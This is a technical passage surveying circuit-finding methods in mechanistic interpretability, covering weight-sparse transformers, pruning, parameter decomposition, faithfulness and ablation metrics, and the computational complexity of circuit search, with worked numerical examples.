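2. In each weight matrix, keep a fixed number of the largest weights, ignoring their signs, and set the rest to zero.

If a matrix held only 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 and could keep two weights, 0.9 and −0.7 would be kept and the others set to zero. A zeroed weight can become nonzero again if a later update makes it large enough. Training starts with all the weights in use and lowers the number kept, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Gao and colleagues also allow only about a quarter of the activations at each location to be nonzero.

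A model can get wider without adding nonzero weights if a larger share of its weights are zero. A 1,000-by-1,000 matrix that keeps 1 in 10 weights has 100,000 nonzero weights. A 10,000-by-10,000 matrix has the same number if it keeps 1 in 1,000, but each row then has an average of 10 nonzero weights instead of 100. In one set of experiments, wider models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted code better and had smaller circuits.

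### Pruning to one task

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two next tokens, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quote. They then searched for the smallest circuit that performs each task. A circuit's nodes are much smaller than attention heads. Each node is a single neuron, one entry (*channel*) of a head's query, key or value, or one place where a layer reads from or writes to a channel of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

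The search gives every node an on-off switch and trains the switches to minimise

objective = task loss + c × number of nodes kept

where c sets how heavily the search penalises size. A node that is switched off keeps its average value over the training text. The usual target was a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 86% each time.

### How the model closes a string

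The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 edges. The tokenizer combines an opening bracket and quote into one token, either `("` or `('`, and the model has to produce the matching `")` or `')`. It does this in two steps:

1. At the opening token, two neurons in the first MLP layer write to two channels of the residual stream. One channel is a *quote detector*, which is positive for both kinds of quote. The other is a *quote-type classifier*, which is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
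2. At the last token of the string, an attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is a positive constant. The head therefore attends to the opening quote and copies its type, which raises the score of the matching closing token.

Suppose there are five tokens so far, the query is 1, and the key is 4 at the opening quote and 0 elsewhere. The opening quote then gets e⁴ / (e⁴ + 4) ≈ 0.93 of the attention.

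| Opening token | Detector (key) | Classifier (value) | Head's output | Next token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `("` | 4 | +1 | +0.93 | `")` |
| `('` | 4 | −1 | −0.93 | `')` |

This account explains why the head attends where it does, which most attribution graphs leave out. The two neurons and the head's key and value channels have only 41 edges to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses 9 of them. Gao and colleagues are optimistic that someone could have found this circuit by following the weights, without task prompts. But only some of the nodes have exactly one meaning across the full range of training text.

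### Predicting a mistake on long lists

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with `]` or `]]`. A value channel is active at every opening bracket, and a head in layer 2 attends equally to all tokens, so its output is the average of that channel over the text so far. The model uses this average as the nesting depth. A head in layer 4 then applies a threshold, and the model outputs `]]` only if the depth is above it.

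An average depends on the length of the text as well as on the number of brackets. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1 and the threshold is 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short flat list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]` |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a comment with two stray brackets | 3 | 15 | 0.20 | `]]` (wrong) |

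Gao and colleagues confirmed both kinds of error. The full, unpruned model failed on long nested lists, and the failures tracked the strength of the depth channel. Dense models of similar ability, trained without the limit on weights, made the same mistake. A tester could have found it by trying long lists, but the circuit gave the researchers a reason to try them and let them correctly predict which way the model would err.

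This circuit was harder to isolate. The researchers merged some redundant parts by hand and rescaled others to compensate. Its six main channels have 283 edges to the rest of the network, and the parts they left out of the simplified account have another 1,217. The researchers doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without task prompts.

### How much smaller the circuits are

Averaged over the tasks, circuits in a sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on the training text. Gao and colleagues checked that each circuit was sufficient by ablating everything else. They also checked that it was necessary by ablating only the circuit, which severely damaged performance. They concede that the circuits wouldn't fully pass causal scrubbing, the stricter test that Variengien applied to the Mary and John circuit.

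The 16-fold figure partly reflects the choice to count edges. Ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges in a dense model, but perhaps only a few in a sparse one, even if both circuits contain the same nodes. Drori (2026), in *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, trained new models on simple stories and counted nodes instead. Sparse models usually still had smaller circuits for choosing between "he" and "she" and for a simplified version of the Mary and John task. For choosing between a full stop and a question mark, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one, and the difference was smaller.

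Gao and colleagues spent about one researcher-day on each circuit they explained, including removing leftover nodes and checking their descriptions by patching. That is not long for an account of a whole task at the level of single weights, since an attribution graph takes a few hours and covers one prompt. But they explained only three circuits by hand, chosen because they looked simple. They could only partly interpret the third, which tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string.

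### Small circuits the model may not use

Drori also found that pruning can produce a circuit that works differently from the model. In one test, the pruned model had to follow male names with "is" and female names with "when", a rule that makes no sense in the stories. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed only about 10 nodes, so pruning finds real behaviour more easily, but it can also assemble a circuit for something the model never learned.

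In other cases, the pruned circuit did a real task differently from the full model. One head in the full model attends from the last token to the name. After pruning, the same head attended equally to every token but still passed on the right information, because the remaining value channels were nearly inactive on everything except names.

These differences affect predictions. In Drori's version of the Mary and John task, a sentence names two people and ends with "him" or "her", referring to the first. Drori pruned one model 100 times, using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can get these sentences right either by finding the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. Of the 77 circuits that reached the target loss, many used the second method and gave almost no probability to the right answer when both people had the same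 gender, while the full model gave it 81% on average.

Drori mostly used zero ablation because it gave smaller circuits, whereas Gao and colleagues used mean ablation. With mean ablation, the circuit for the pronoun task had about 100 nodes. Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and leaves open whether sparse training itself is worthwhile. The bracket counter has better support than most circuits here, because the full model made the error that the circuit predicted.

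### The cost of zeros

Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. Part of the reason is that an H100 processor can do about 989 trillion operations per second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion outside the units built for this. A sparse model's nonzero weights are scattered through its matrices and don't form solid blocks. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that models of this kind can never be as efficient as dense ones. They don't expect anyone to train a frontier model this way.

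They also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as a challenge in November 2026. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) trains models with about 416 million weights to suggest steps in computer-checked proofs. Its sparsest model sets 90% of the weights to zero, leaving about 42 million. Because it keeps 1 weight in 10 rather than 1 in 1,000, each neuron has many more connections to read.

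Even the sparsest models don't fully separate concepts. In more complex tasks, a concept is often spread over several nodes that also do other things, though less than in dense models. Some nodes, like the channel for nesting depth, also carry information in how strongly they are active, so describing when they are active isn't enough.

### Bridges to existing models

A sparse model would be more useful if it could explain a dense one that people already use. Gao and colleagues tried to build one by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with *bridges* between them before each attention or MLP layer. One part of each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and another translates them back. Training rewards accurate translation. It also rewards mixtures of the two models, in which one model runs the first layers and the other runs the rest,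 for matching the dense model's outputs.

To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and translated the change to a four-layer dense model. On a double-quoted string, they moved the sparse model's quote-type channel towards its value for a single quote. This sharply raised the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote. In a second test, they changed a channel that marks lines ending in a colon, such as `while True:`. This made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, but the effect was weaker.

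So a node found in the sparse model can point to a direction that controls the dense one. These two examples don't show that the dense model computes the quote type in the same way as the sparse one, and the evidence on that is mixed. Much the same tokens are hard for sparse and dense models to predict, and the agreement is about as close as between two dense models trained from different random seeds. But *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* compared the most important heads in GPT-2 before and after its attention was made sparse, and found limited overlap, though above chance. That method is meant to reorganise the computation rather than preserve the original circuit.

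Gao and colleagues suggest saving computation by training bridged models only on narrow, important kinds of text, such as deception or refusals. They also propose training a series of sparse models up to the level of GPT-3, hoping that the circuits found in them also appear in larger dense models.

### Can one weight have a meaning?

If each neuron has only a few connections, researchers can try to explain the connections one by one. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set a single MLP weight to zero and recorded where in a text the predictions changed most. A language model then wrote short Python functions to identify those places, for example by checking whether the current word is "import" or "from".

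To score a function, they kept the weight at zero everywhere except where the function applies (*recovery*), and then everywhere except where it doesn't apply (*inverse*). Each measure is the share of the damage that this repairs:

score = smaller of recovery and (1 − inverse)

Suppose removing the weight raises the loss by 0.0010. Restoring it only where the function applies leaves a rise of 0.0002, so recovery is 0.8. Restoring it only everywhere else leaves a rise of 0.0009, so inverse is 0.1. The score is 0.8, just above the pass mark of 0.75. Functions that apply to more than half of all tokens don't count, since they could pass by being too broad.

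| Model | Passed on the text used to write the function | Passed on new text | Passed reliably across ten more samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. In the sparse models, about a quarter of the weights that affect predictions most passed the strictest test. Descriptions of dense weights mostly fitted the particular text that produced them. One neuron in the Python model that responds to numbers had separate input weights for one-, two- and three-digit numbers, which the label "detects numbers" would hide.

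Most nonzero weights failed even in the better model. Some may have a clear role that these functions can't express, such as acting only inside an open string. The rates also depend on which language model writes the functions, with differences of up to about 30 percentage points, though the order of the four models stayed the same. A passing function shows when a weight matters, but not what it contributes.

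### Splitting up the weights of a trained model

Other groups leave the model as it is and look for a better way to divide its weights. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a paper from Goodfire, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + remainder

Each piece reads along one direction, v, and writes along another, u. A second network estimates which pieces the model needs at each token. Training favours using few pieces and keeps the remainder small. It also requires the output to stay nearly the same when the other pieces are removed, fully or partly, in any combination. There are too many combinations to try, so training includes an adversary that searches for the most damaging ones.

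The adversary is meant to catch pieces that cancel each other out. If piece A adds 2 to a logit and piece B subtracts 2, removing both changes nothing, so a simpler test would classify both as unnecessary. Removing only one shifts the logit by 2, so this method counts both as necessary.

Bushnaq and colleagues divided a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into about 10,000 active pieces, of which the model needed an average of 205 at each token. Running it on only the needed pieces raised the loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. Giving the method up to eight times as many pieces didn't increase the number it used, so the method seems to avoid the feature splitting seen in transcoders. The pieces can also span several attention heads. One pair makes several heads in a layer attend to recent tokens, which a head-by-head analysis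 would describe as separate mechanisms.

They then looked for the pieces behind single predictions. For "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586:

| How they chose the pieces | Pieces kept | Probability of "her" with only these pieces | With adversarial removal of the others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the adversary | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| With the adversary | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

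The six pieces are easy to interpret, with one path carrying the fact that the princess is female and another predicting a pronoun after the verb, but they leave out the pieces that suppress other answers. A prompt that ends by closing an angle bracket gave a similar contrast, with 14 pieces in one graph and 158 in the other. Small circuits can therefore make a computation look much simpler than it is. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 pieces. Their method also isn't fully robust, because a longer adversarial search still finds sets of supposedly unneeded pieces whose removal ruins the model's output.

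As a practical test, the researchers rewrote one piece of the model by hand so that it would complete emoticons as a surprised face, `:o`. The edit worked, but fine-tuning on 947 examples had fewer side effects. They had also picked a task for which the model has unusually specialised pieces.

The method may not carry over easily to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) applied it to one matrix in Gemma-2-2B and one in Qwen3-8B. They showed a language model four texts that activate one piece and a fifth that activates a different piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% and 22% of the time, about the same as guessing. With pieces from their own method, it was right 62% and 57% of the time. Their method links each piece to a feature in the model's activations and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of their own matrix,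 so the training signal doesn't have to pass back through all the later layers. In GPT-2 small, it also recovered pieces that match known steps of the Mary and John circuit. But they haven't decomposed a whole large model.

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combines decomposition with weight sparsity, an approach that needs less compute. It approximates each matrix W as a product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros, so each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. In a standard exact decomposition of one of GPT-2 small's MLP output matrices, each unit connects to nearly all of the 3,072 inputs and 768 outputs, for a total of about 3,840 connections.

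When Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices of GPT-2 small, the loss was 3.90. Adjusting the remaining nonzero values lowered it to 3.44, compared with 3.45 for a sparse model they trained from scratch with the same number of nonzero weights. This took 20.6 million tokens, compared with 2.9 billion for the model trained from scratch, although their method also benefits from GPT-2's original training. On two of four tasks, the two models' circuits were about equally good. On the other two, including the Mary and John task, removing the new method's circuit hurt performance, while removing the circuit of the model trained from scratch had almost no effect.

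These models keep about a third of their weights, so their circuits are far less sparse than those of Gao and colleagues. Yan and colleagues also tested single matrices in models of up to 27 billion parameters, and the circuits they found needed fewer connections than those built from transcoder features. They warn that the units can still interact and may have more than one meaning.

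## Testing whether a proposed circuit is right

Drori's pruned circuits sometimes did a task differently from the full model, so a circuit that works in isolation may still be the wrong explanation of how the model does the task. A proposed circuit therefore needs several separate checks. It should produce the behaviour on its own, and removing it from the network should eliminate the behaviour while doing little harm to other tasks. These results should hold for new prompts and other reasonable ablation methods.

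Each check multiplies the work. Testing 10 circuit sizes with 3 kinds of ablation on 5 tasks produces 150 scores, and repeating that on 100 samples of prompts produces 15,000. Computers can do most of this, but people still have to write contrasting prompts for every task and work out what a failed check implies.

### Sufficiency, necessity and side effects

In their tests of JuntaLearner, Vaidyanathan and colleagues measure sufficiency and necessity on a common scale:

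faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything patched) / (intact − everything patched)

kill = (intact − circuit removed) / (intact − everything patched)

Each term is an average logit difference over prompts that the search did not use. "Circuit alone" means patching every component outside the circuit, and "circuit removed" means patching only the components inside it. Suppose the logit difference is 3.5 in the intact model, −0.5 with everything patched, 3.1 for the circuit alone and 1.9 with the circuit removed. Then

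faithfulness = (3.1 + 0.5) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.90

kill = (3.5 − 1.9) / (3.5 + 0.5) = 0.40

The circuit is nearly sufficient, but the model keeps 60% of the behaviour without it, so something else in the model can also produce that behaviour. It could be backup heads that compensate for the damage (self-repair) or a second route that is always active. Measuring only faithfulness would not reveal this. For neuron circuits, Arora and colleagues used a completeness score with an ideal value of 0, and kill is 1 minus that score.

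A high kill score can mislead as well, because removing components that many tasks depend on will damage this one too. Vaidyanathan and colleagues therefore subtract the average damage to other tasks:

net = min(1, kill) − average of max(0, kill on each other task)

If removing the circuit in the example gives kill scores of 0.30, 0.15 and −0.20 on three other tasks, the average damage is (0.30 + 0.15 + 0) / 3 = 0.15, and net is 0.25. The −0.20 is replaced with zero so that an improvement on one task can't offset damage to another. The cap of 1 also matters in practice, because patching the Mary and John circuit in GPT-2 small did more damage than patching all the heads, which would give a kill score of 1.29 without the cap.

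Kill and net scores can lead to opposite conclusions. In Qwen3-1.7B, a widely used gradient-based method matched the best methods on kill for four of five tasks, but its net score was negative on three of them because it kept choosing the same heads for different tasks. Net also depends on which other tasks the researchers include. If two tasks share components, as Merullo and colleagues found for the Mary and John task and the coloured-objects task, even a correct circuit will get a low net score.

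### Comparing circuits of different sizes

The whole model is a perfectly faithful circuit, so a score means little without the circuit's size. Most automated methods rank all components, which gives one circuit for every size. The MIB benchmark summarises the resulting curve in two ways. The *circuit performance ratio* (CPR) is the area under the faithfulness curve, where higher is better. The *circuit-model distance* (CMD) is the area between that curve and 1, where lower is better. Suppose two rankings have these scores:

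| | Faithfulness at half the sizes | Faithfulness at the other half | CPR | CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Ranking B | 0.8 | 1.4 | 1.10 | 0.30 |

A faithfulness of 1.4 means that the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, perhaps because it leaves out components that lower the answer's score, such as the negative name movers. This overshoot raises CPR, so ranking B does better on that metric, but ranking A does better on CMD, which counts any difference from the model as an error.

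Both measures give circuits with 1 to 2% of the components the same weight as circuits with 50 to 51%, where nearly any ranking succeeds. Vaidyanathan and colleagues propose a *circuit recognition score* (CRS), which gives small circuits more weight:

CRS = Σ wⱼ × min(1, hⱼ) / Σ wⱼ

Here hⱼ is the score at the j-th size, and wⱼ is the spacing between neighbouring sizes on a logarithmic scale, so going from 1% to 2% counts as much as going from 50% to 100%. On subject-verb agreement in Qwen3-1.7B, one ranking recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards. Another scored zero until the circuit held about 1% of the components, and then overshot. The second ranking did slightly better on both CPR and CMD, but the first did better on CRS, 0.76 to 0.59. CRS doesn't penalise overshoot, however, so it can't replace CMD.

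The choice of test can also favour one method over another. JuntaLearner trains by patching the circuit, as the kill test does. With its default settings, it beat Matryoshka Attribution on kill in 12 of 15 combinations of model and task. Matryoshka Attribution trains by patching everything outside the circuit, as the faithfulness test does, and it won on faithfulness in 8 of the 15.

### The score depends on the ablation

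Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, identify six decisions behind every ablation test, including whether to ablate components or connections, what to put in their place, and at which token positions. The seven earlier studies they compared had all made different combinations of choices. They then rescored the Mary and John circuit, which had kept 87% of the logit difference in the original test:

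| Change to the test | Effect on the circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate connections instead of whole heads | higher, with a median well over 100% in the version closest to the original hypothesis |
| Use outputs from single sentences instead of averages | lower |
| Ablate at every token position instead of only those outside the circuit | lower |
| Average over more of the three-name sentences | higher |
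| Calculate a percentage for each prompt before averaging | higher |

The last change can have a large effect. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 0.5 on another, while the circuit's is 3 and 1.5. Both average 2.25, so dividing the averages gives a score of 100%. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75% and 300%, which average 187.5%.

On a few real prompts, the score reached tens of thousands of percent. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) argues that such variation between prompts is largely harmless, because the worst scores often result from how the score is defined rather than from defects in the circuit. For example, when the logit difference in the denominator is near zero, a small error produces a huge percentage. Near-zero denominators are less likely to explain the spread among ordinary prompts, where Miller and colleagues found that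 the middle half of the scores could span 50 percentage points.

Even when researchers know exactly how a model works, which circuit counts as correct depends on the type of ablation. Tracr compiles a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know how the transformer works. In one such model, which calculates what share of the characters so far are "x", a connection carries only the position of each token. Positions are the same in every prompt of equal length, so replacing the connection's value with the one from another prompt of that length changes nothing, but setting it to zero destroys the position information. Conmy and colleagues defined the correct circuit as the connections needed under zero ablation, but tested three search methods that replaced values with those from other prompts, and all three seemed to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used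 the same type of ablation to define the circuit and to search for it, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

So the choice of ablation partly defines the task. For the Mary and John sentences, zero ablation would require the circuit to include whatever makes the model produce a name at all. Mean ablation preserves that behavior, so the circuit only has to include what determines which name the model produces. Either method can be reasonable, but their scores measure different things and aren't directly comparable.

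Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, try to avoid choosing a contrasting prompt. They calculate gradients on several paraphrases of each prompt, look for directions that the gradients share, and rank heads and MLP matrices by how much they contribute to those directions. In GPT-2 small, the ten highest-ranked heads all belonged to the known Mary and John circuit. But their main test still patches in activations from altered prompts, so the contrast affects the evaluation, though not the search.

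### Patching a path the model doesn't use

Researchers sometimes patch a single direction in a component's activations instead of the whole component, hoping to isolate one feature. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, show how this can succeed with a direction that the model doesn't use. Their simplest example is a network that turns a number x into three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and then calculates

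output = 0 × first + 2 × second + 1 × third = x

The third value carries the signal. The output ignores the first value, and the second is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but never varies. Suppose a researcher runs the network on x = 1 and patches in activations from x = 5 along the diagonal between the first two values:

1. The hidden values are (1, 0, 1) for x = 1 and (5, 0, 5) for x = 5, so they differ by (4, 0, 4).
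2. The part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (2, 2, 0).
3. Adding it to the values for x = 1 gives (3, 2, 1).
4. The output is 0 × 3 + 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The patch produced this output by switching on the dormant value in response to a difference in the ignored one. Because the output is exactly what the network would give for x = 5, the diagonal direction misleadingly appears to carry the input.

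An MLP layer has plenty of room for such directions. In GPT-2 small, each layer's output matrix turns 3,072 neuron activations into 768 numbers, so changes along at least 2,304 dimensions have no effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction that carries the position of the repeated name in the Mary and John task. They used *distributed alignment search*, which trains a direction until patching it produces the desired answer. They searched the MLP in layer 8, which lies between the S-inhibition heads and the name movers but contributes almost nothing to the known circuit:

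| What they patched in the layer 8 MLP | Fall in the logit difference |
|---|---|
| All the neuron activations | −8% |
| The learned direction | 46.7% |
| The learned direction without the part that the output ignores | 13.5% |

If the direction carried the position, removing the ignored part should have made little difference. A direction learned in the residual stream passed a similar check, with its effect falling only from 140.7% to 127.5%. Makelov and colleagues also connect the illusion to fact editing. An edit to one weight matrix can work by activating a dormant path, which would help explain why Hase and colleagues could change facts at almost any layer.

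Other researchers dispute the idea of a dormant path. Makelov and colleagues themselves mention another description of the result, in which the component contains two directions whose effects normally cancel out and the patch changes only one. They consider it implausible that so many MLP layers contain such pairs for a real purpose.

In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a more general account. They prove that if you split an activation vector into perpendicular parts and patch each part separately, the effects add up, to a first approximation, to the effect of patching the whole vector. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has the opposite effect. In the table above, the rest of the MLP would have to contribute about −55%.

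Training tends to find such parts because its usual objective rewards ever larger effects. Tanyel and Ayvaz trained a direction just before the output of Qwen2.5-0.5B to change the model's judgement of a film review. Patching this direction moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input. Across fourteen models, training directions to match the effect of replacing the input removed most of the excess. A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a direction carries the concept. Tanyel and Ayvaz suggest comparing each learned direction with a patch of the whole activation vector at the same place, since that patch requires no training.

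### Different circuits that fit equally well

Even a circuit that matches the model on every possible input may not be the only one. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, give a small example with two inputs, a and b, each 0 or 1. Six components feed an output that is 1 when an odd number of them are 1, an operation written ⊕:

| Component | Value |
|---|---|
| 1 | b |
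| 2 and 3 | a |
| 4 and 5 | a ⊕ b |
| 6 | b ⊕ b, which is always 0 |

The duplicates cancel, so the output is always b. Component 1 alone produces b, and so do components 2 and 4 together, since a ⊕ (a ⊕ b) = b. Both circuits are perfectly faithful, but one copies b and the other reconstructs it from a and a ⊕ b. Further testing of their outputs cannot show which explanation is right.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, found something similar in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. The task was to complete a range of years with a later year. Two settings of the same search method gave circuits with 10 and 28 connections. Each disagreed with the model on about 20% of prompts, but the circuits had an overlap of only 0.086, measured as

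overlap = connections in both circuits / connections in either circuit

For circuits of these sizes, this means 3 shared connections out of 35. But some of the disagreement may reflect bad circuits. On the Mary and John task, the circuits for the same model gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of prompts, so there was little reason to expect the circuits to match each other.

The sample of prompts also matters. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 random samples from each dataset, allowing repeats, and reran the whole search on each. Pairs of the resulting circuits had an average overlap of 0.56 across three models and three tasks. Circuits were less stable in the two Llama models than in GPT-2 small. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average overlap is above 0.8.

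The effects measured by exact patching vary from prompt to prompt, and gradient-based estimates add more noise. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's effect was typically about half its mean. Exact patching takes two runs per connection per prompt, so a model with 30,000 connections would need 6 million runs for 100 prompts. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues used exact patching only in GPT-2 small.

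Using more prompts can reduce the differences between samples, and *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* reports a new search method that reduces them substantially. The same paper found that rewording prompts causes a deeper problem, because different templates tend to activate different circuits. Méloux and colleagues found a fairly high overlap of 0.80 between circuits for reworded prompts, so the severity probably depends on how much the wording changes. If the model uses a different circuit for each template, more data from one template won't reveal the circuits for the others.

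### Stricter tests and their price

*Causal scrubbing* tests the explanation as well as the list of components. Suppose the explanation is that a head passes on only the position where the repeated name first appeared. Replacing the head's output with its output from another sentence with the same arrangement should then make no difference. Causal scrubbing makes all the swaps that the explanation allows and measures how much of the behaviour remains. This test is much harder to pass than an ordinary ablation test, and the Mary and John circuit scored far lower when Variengien tried it.

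A component can also have different roles on different paths, so the full method treats every path from input to output separately. In GPT-2 small, a path through attention heads can use any one of 12 heads, or none, in each of 12 layers. That gives 13¹² (about 23 trillion) paths, before counting any MLPs. Miller and colleagues consider it often intractable to test paths separately, and they left such tests out of their experiments.

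Statistical tests take less computation. Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned three ideals into tests:

- *Equivalence*: on a random prompt, the circuit should be about as likely to score above the model as below it.
- *Independence*: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to the model's.
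- *Minimality*: removing any connection should matter more than removing one from a random path that the researchers added to the circuit.

They applied the tests to six published circuits, including two in Tracr models:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled programs (Tracr) | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequences, in a small transformer | fail | pass | pass |
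| Python documentation, in a small transformer | fail | fail | pass |
| Mary and John, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |
| Later years, in GPT-2 small | fail | fail | fail |

The compiled programs show that a correct circuit can pass. A circuit that fails isn't necessarily arbitrary. The two in GPT-2 small were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections in the Mary and John circuit and about half of those in the year circuit with little loss of faithfulness.

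Passing the equivalence and independence tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because their null hypothesis is that the circuit is ideal. A circuit passes unless the data show otherwise, so a small sample makes passing easier. A circuit equivalent to the model could score above it on only 3 of 10 prompts by chance, but a circuit that does so on only 300 of 1,000 almost certainly differs from the model. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often bad circuits pass.

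Hadad and colleagues use proof instead of sampling to test circuits. They join the circuit to a copy of the full network, feed both the same input, and use a program called a verifier to check whether any input in a continuous region can make the outputs differ by more than a set amount. The region might include every image whose pixels differ only slightly from a given photograph. A second guarantee covers every value the ablated parts could take for inputs in the region. Circuits found by ordinary sampling methods can stop being faithful after even tiny changes to the input.

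They also distinguish four meanings of "minimal", which the six-component example illustrates:

| Kind of minimal circuit | What it guarantees | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Quasi-minimal | removing at least one particular component breaks it | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 |
| Locally minimal | removing any single component breaks it | 1, 2, 3 |
| Subset-minimal | removing any group of components breaks it | 2, 4 |
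| Cardinally minimal | no smaller circuit works | 1 |

The second row shows the weakness of testing components one at a time. Each of components 1, 2 and 3 seems essential, but the circuit still works if 2 and 3 are both removed. For a network with 1,000 components, finding a quasi-minimal circuit takes about 10 checks, while finding a locally minimal one can take on the order of a million. Each check may require a difficult proof. Hadad and colleagues worked with standard vision models from verification research, not large language models. Which region to choose is also less clear for text, since most small changes to a token's vector don't correspond to any word.

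### Searching for the smallest circuit

Researchers can't try every subset of components, and Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) prove in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that many versions of the search are intractable in the worst case, even for cleverer algorithms. In one version, the algorithm is given a network made only of MLP layers, a single input and a size limit, and must find a circuit within the limit that gives the same output as the whole network, or report that none exists. This problem is *NP-hard*, which means that an algorithm that solved every case in time that grows only polynomially with the network's size could also be used to solve a large family of other problems that no known algorithm solves that quickly.

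Finding the smallest circuit can be hard even when the number of layers is limited. For many versions of the problem, no efficient method can guarantee even a circuit close to the smallest size, unless widely held assumptions in complexity theory are false. Requiring the circuit to match the network on all possible inputs can make the problem even harder.

Less ambitious searches are feasible. One finds a quasi-minimal circuit by removing neurons in any fixed order. Since the full network produces the behaviour and the empty one doesn't, removing some neuron along the way must break it. A binary search finds such a neuron in about 20 checks for a network of a million. The resulting circuit works and can't do without that neuron, but any number of its other neurons may be unnecessary. Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why circuits can look convincing in experiments without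 being faithful more generally.

Worst-case results don't show how hard the search is in networks that people train. A problem can be NP-hard even if only some cases are hard, and training may produce networks with enough structure to make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues expect real problems to be at least as hard as their analysis suggests, but they studied networks without attention. Most researchers also don't need the smallest circuit. Checking whether a given circuit reproduces the output on one prompt takes a single run, even if it is hard to prove that no smaller circuit exists.

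### Judging a published circuit

A reader can check a published circuit in this order, starting with the questions that are easiest to answer from a paper:

1. Do the researchers specify the behaviour, the prompts, the measure and what they put in place of the ablated parts?
2. Is the circuit both faithful and necessary at a stated size, and does it do better than random circuits of that size?
3. Does removing it leave other tasks mostly intact?
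4. Do the scores hold for individual prompts, for other wordings and for a second kind of ablation?
5. If the claim concerns a learned direction, does the effect survive without the part that later components ignore, and how does it compare with patching the whole activation vector?
6. Does the search find much the same circuit on a new sample of prompts, and did anyone look for a different circuit that fits equally well?
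7. Does the explanation correctly predict something new about the full model, such as a mistake that nobody had noticed?

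## Automating the search and the explanation

Once someone has chosen the task, the prompts and the measure, a program can do most of the search for the model components that produce a behaviour. AI agents have only recently begun to work out what those components do, and their explanations are much harder to check than the results of the search.

### Removing one connection at a time

An early search program, ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery), automates the long series of patching experiments in the workflow that Conmy and colleagues described. It treats the whole network as the circuit and then removes the connections that the task doesn't need:

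1. Run the model on the altered prompts and save the value that each connection carries.
2. Go through the components in reverse order, starting at the output.
3. For each connection into the current component, substitute the saved value, leaving all earlier removals in place.
4. Measure how much further the circuit's predictions move from the full model's.
5. If they move by less than a threshold τ, remove the connection permanently. Otherwise restore it.

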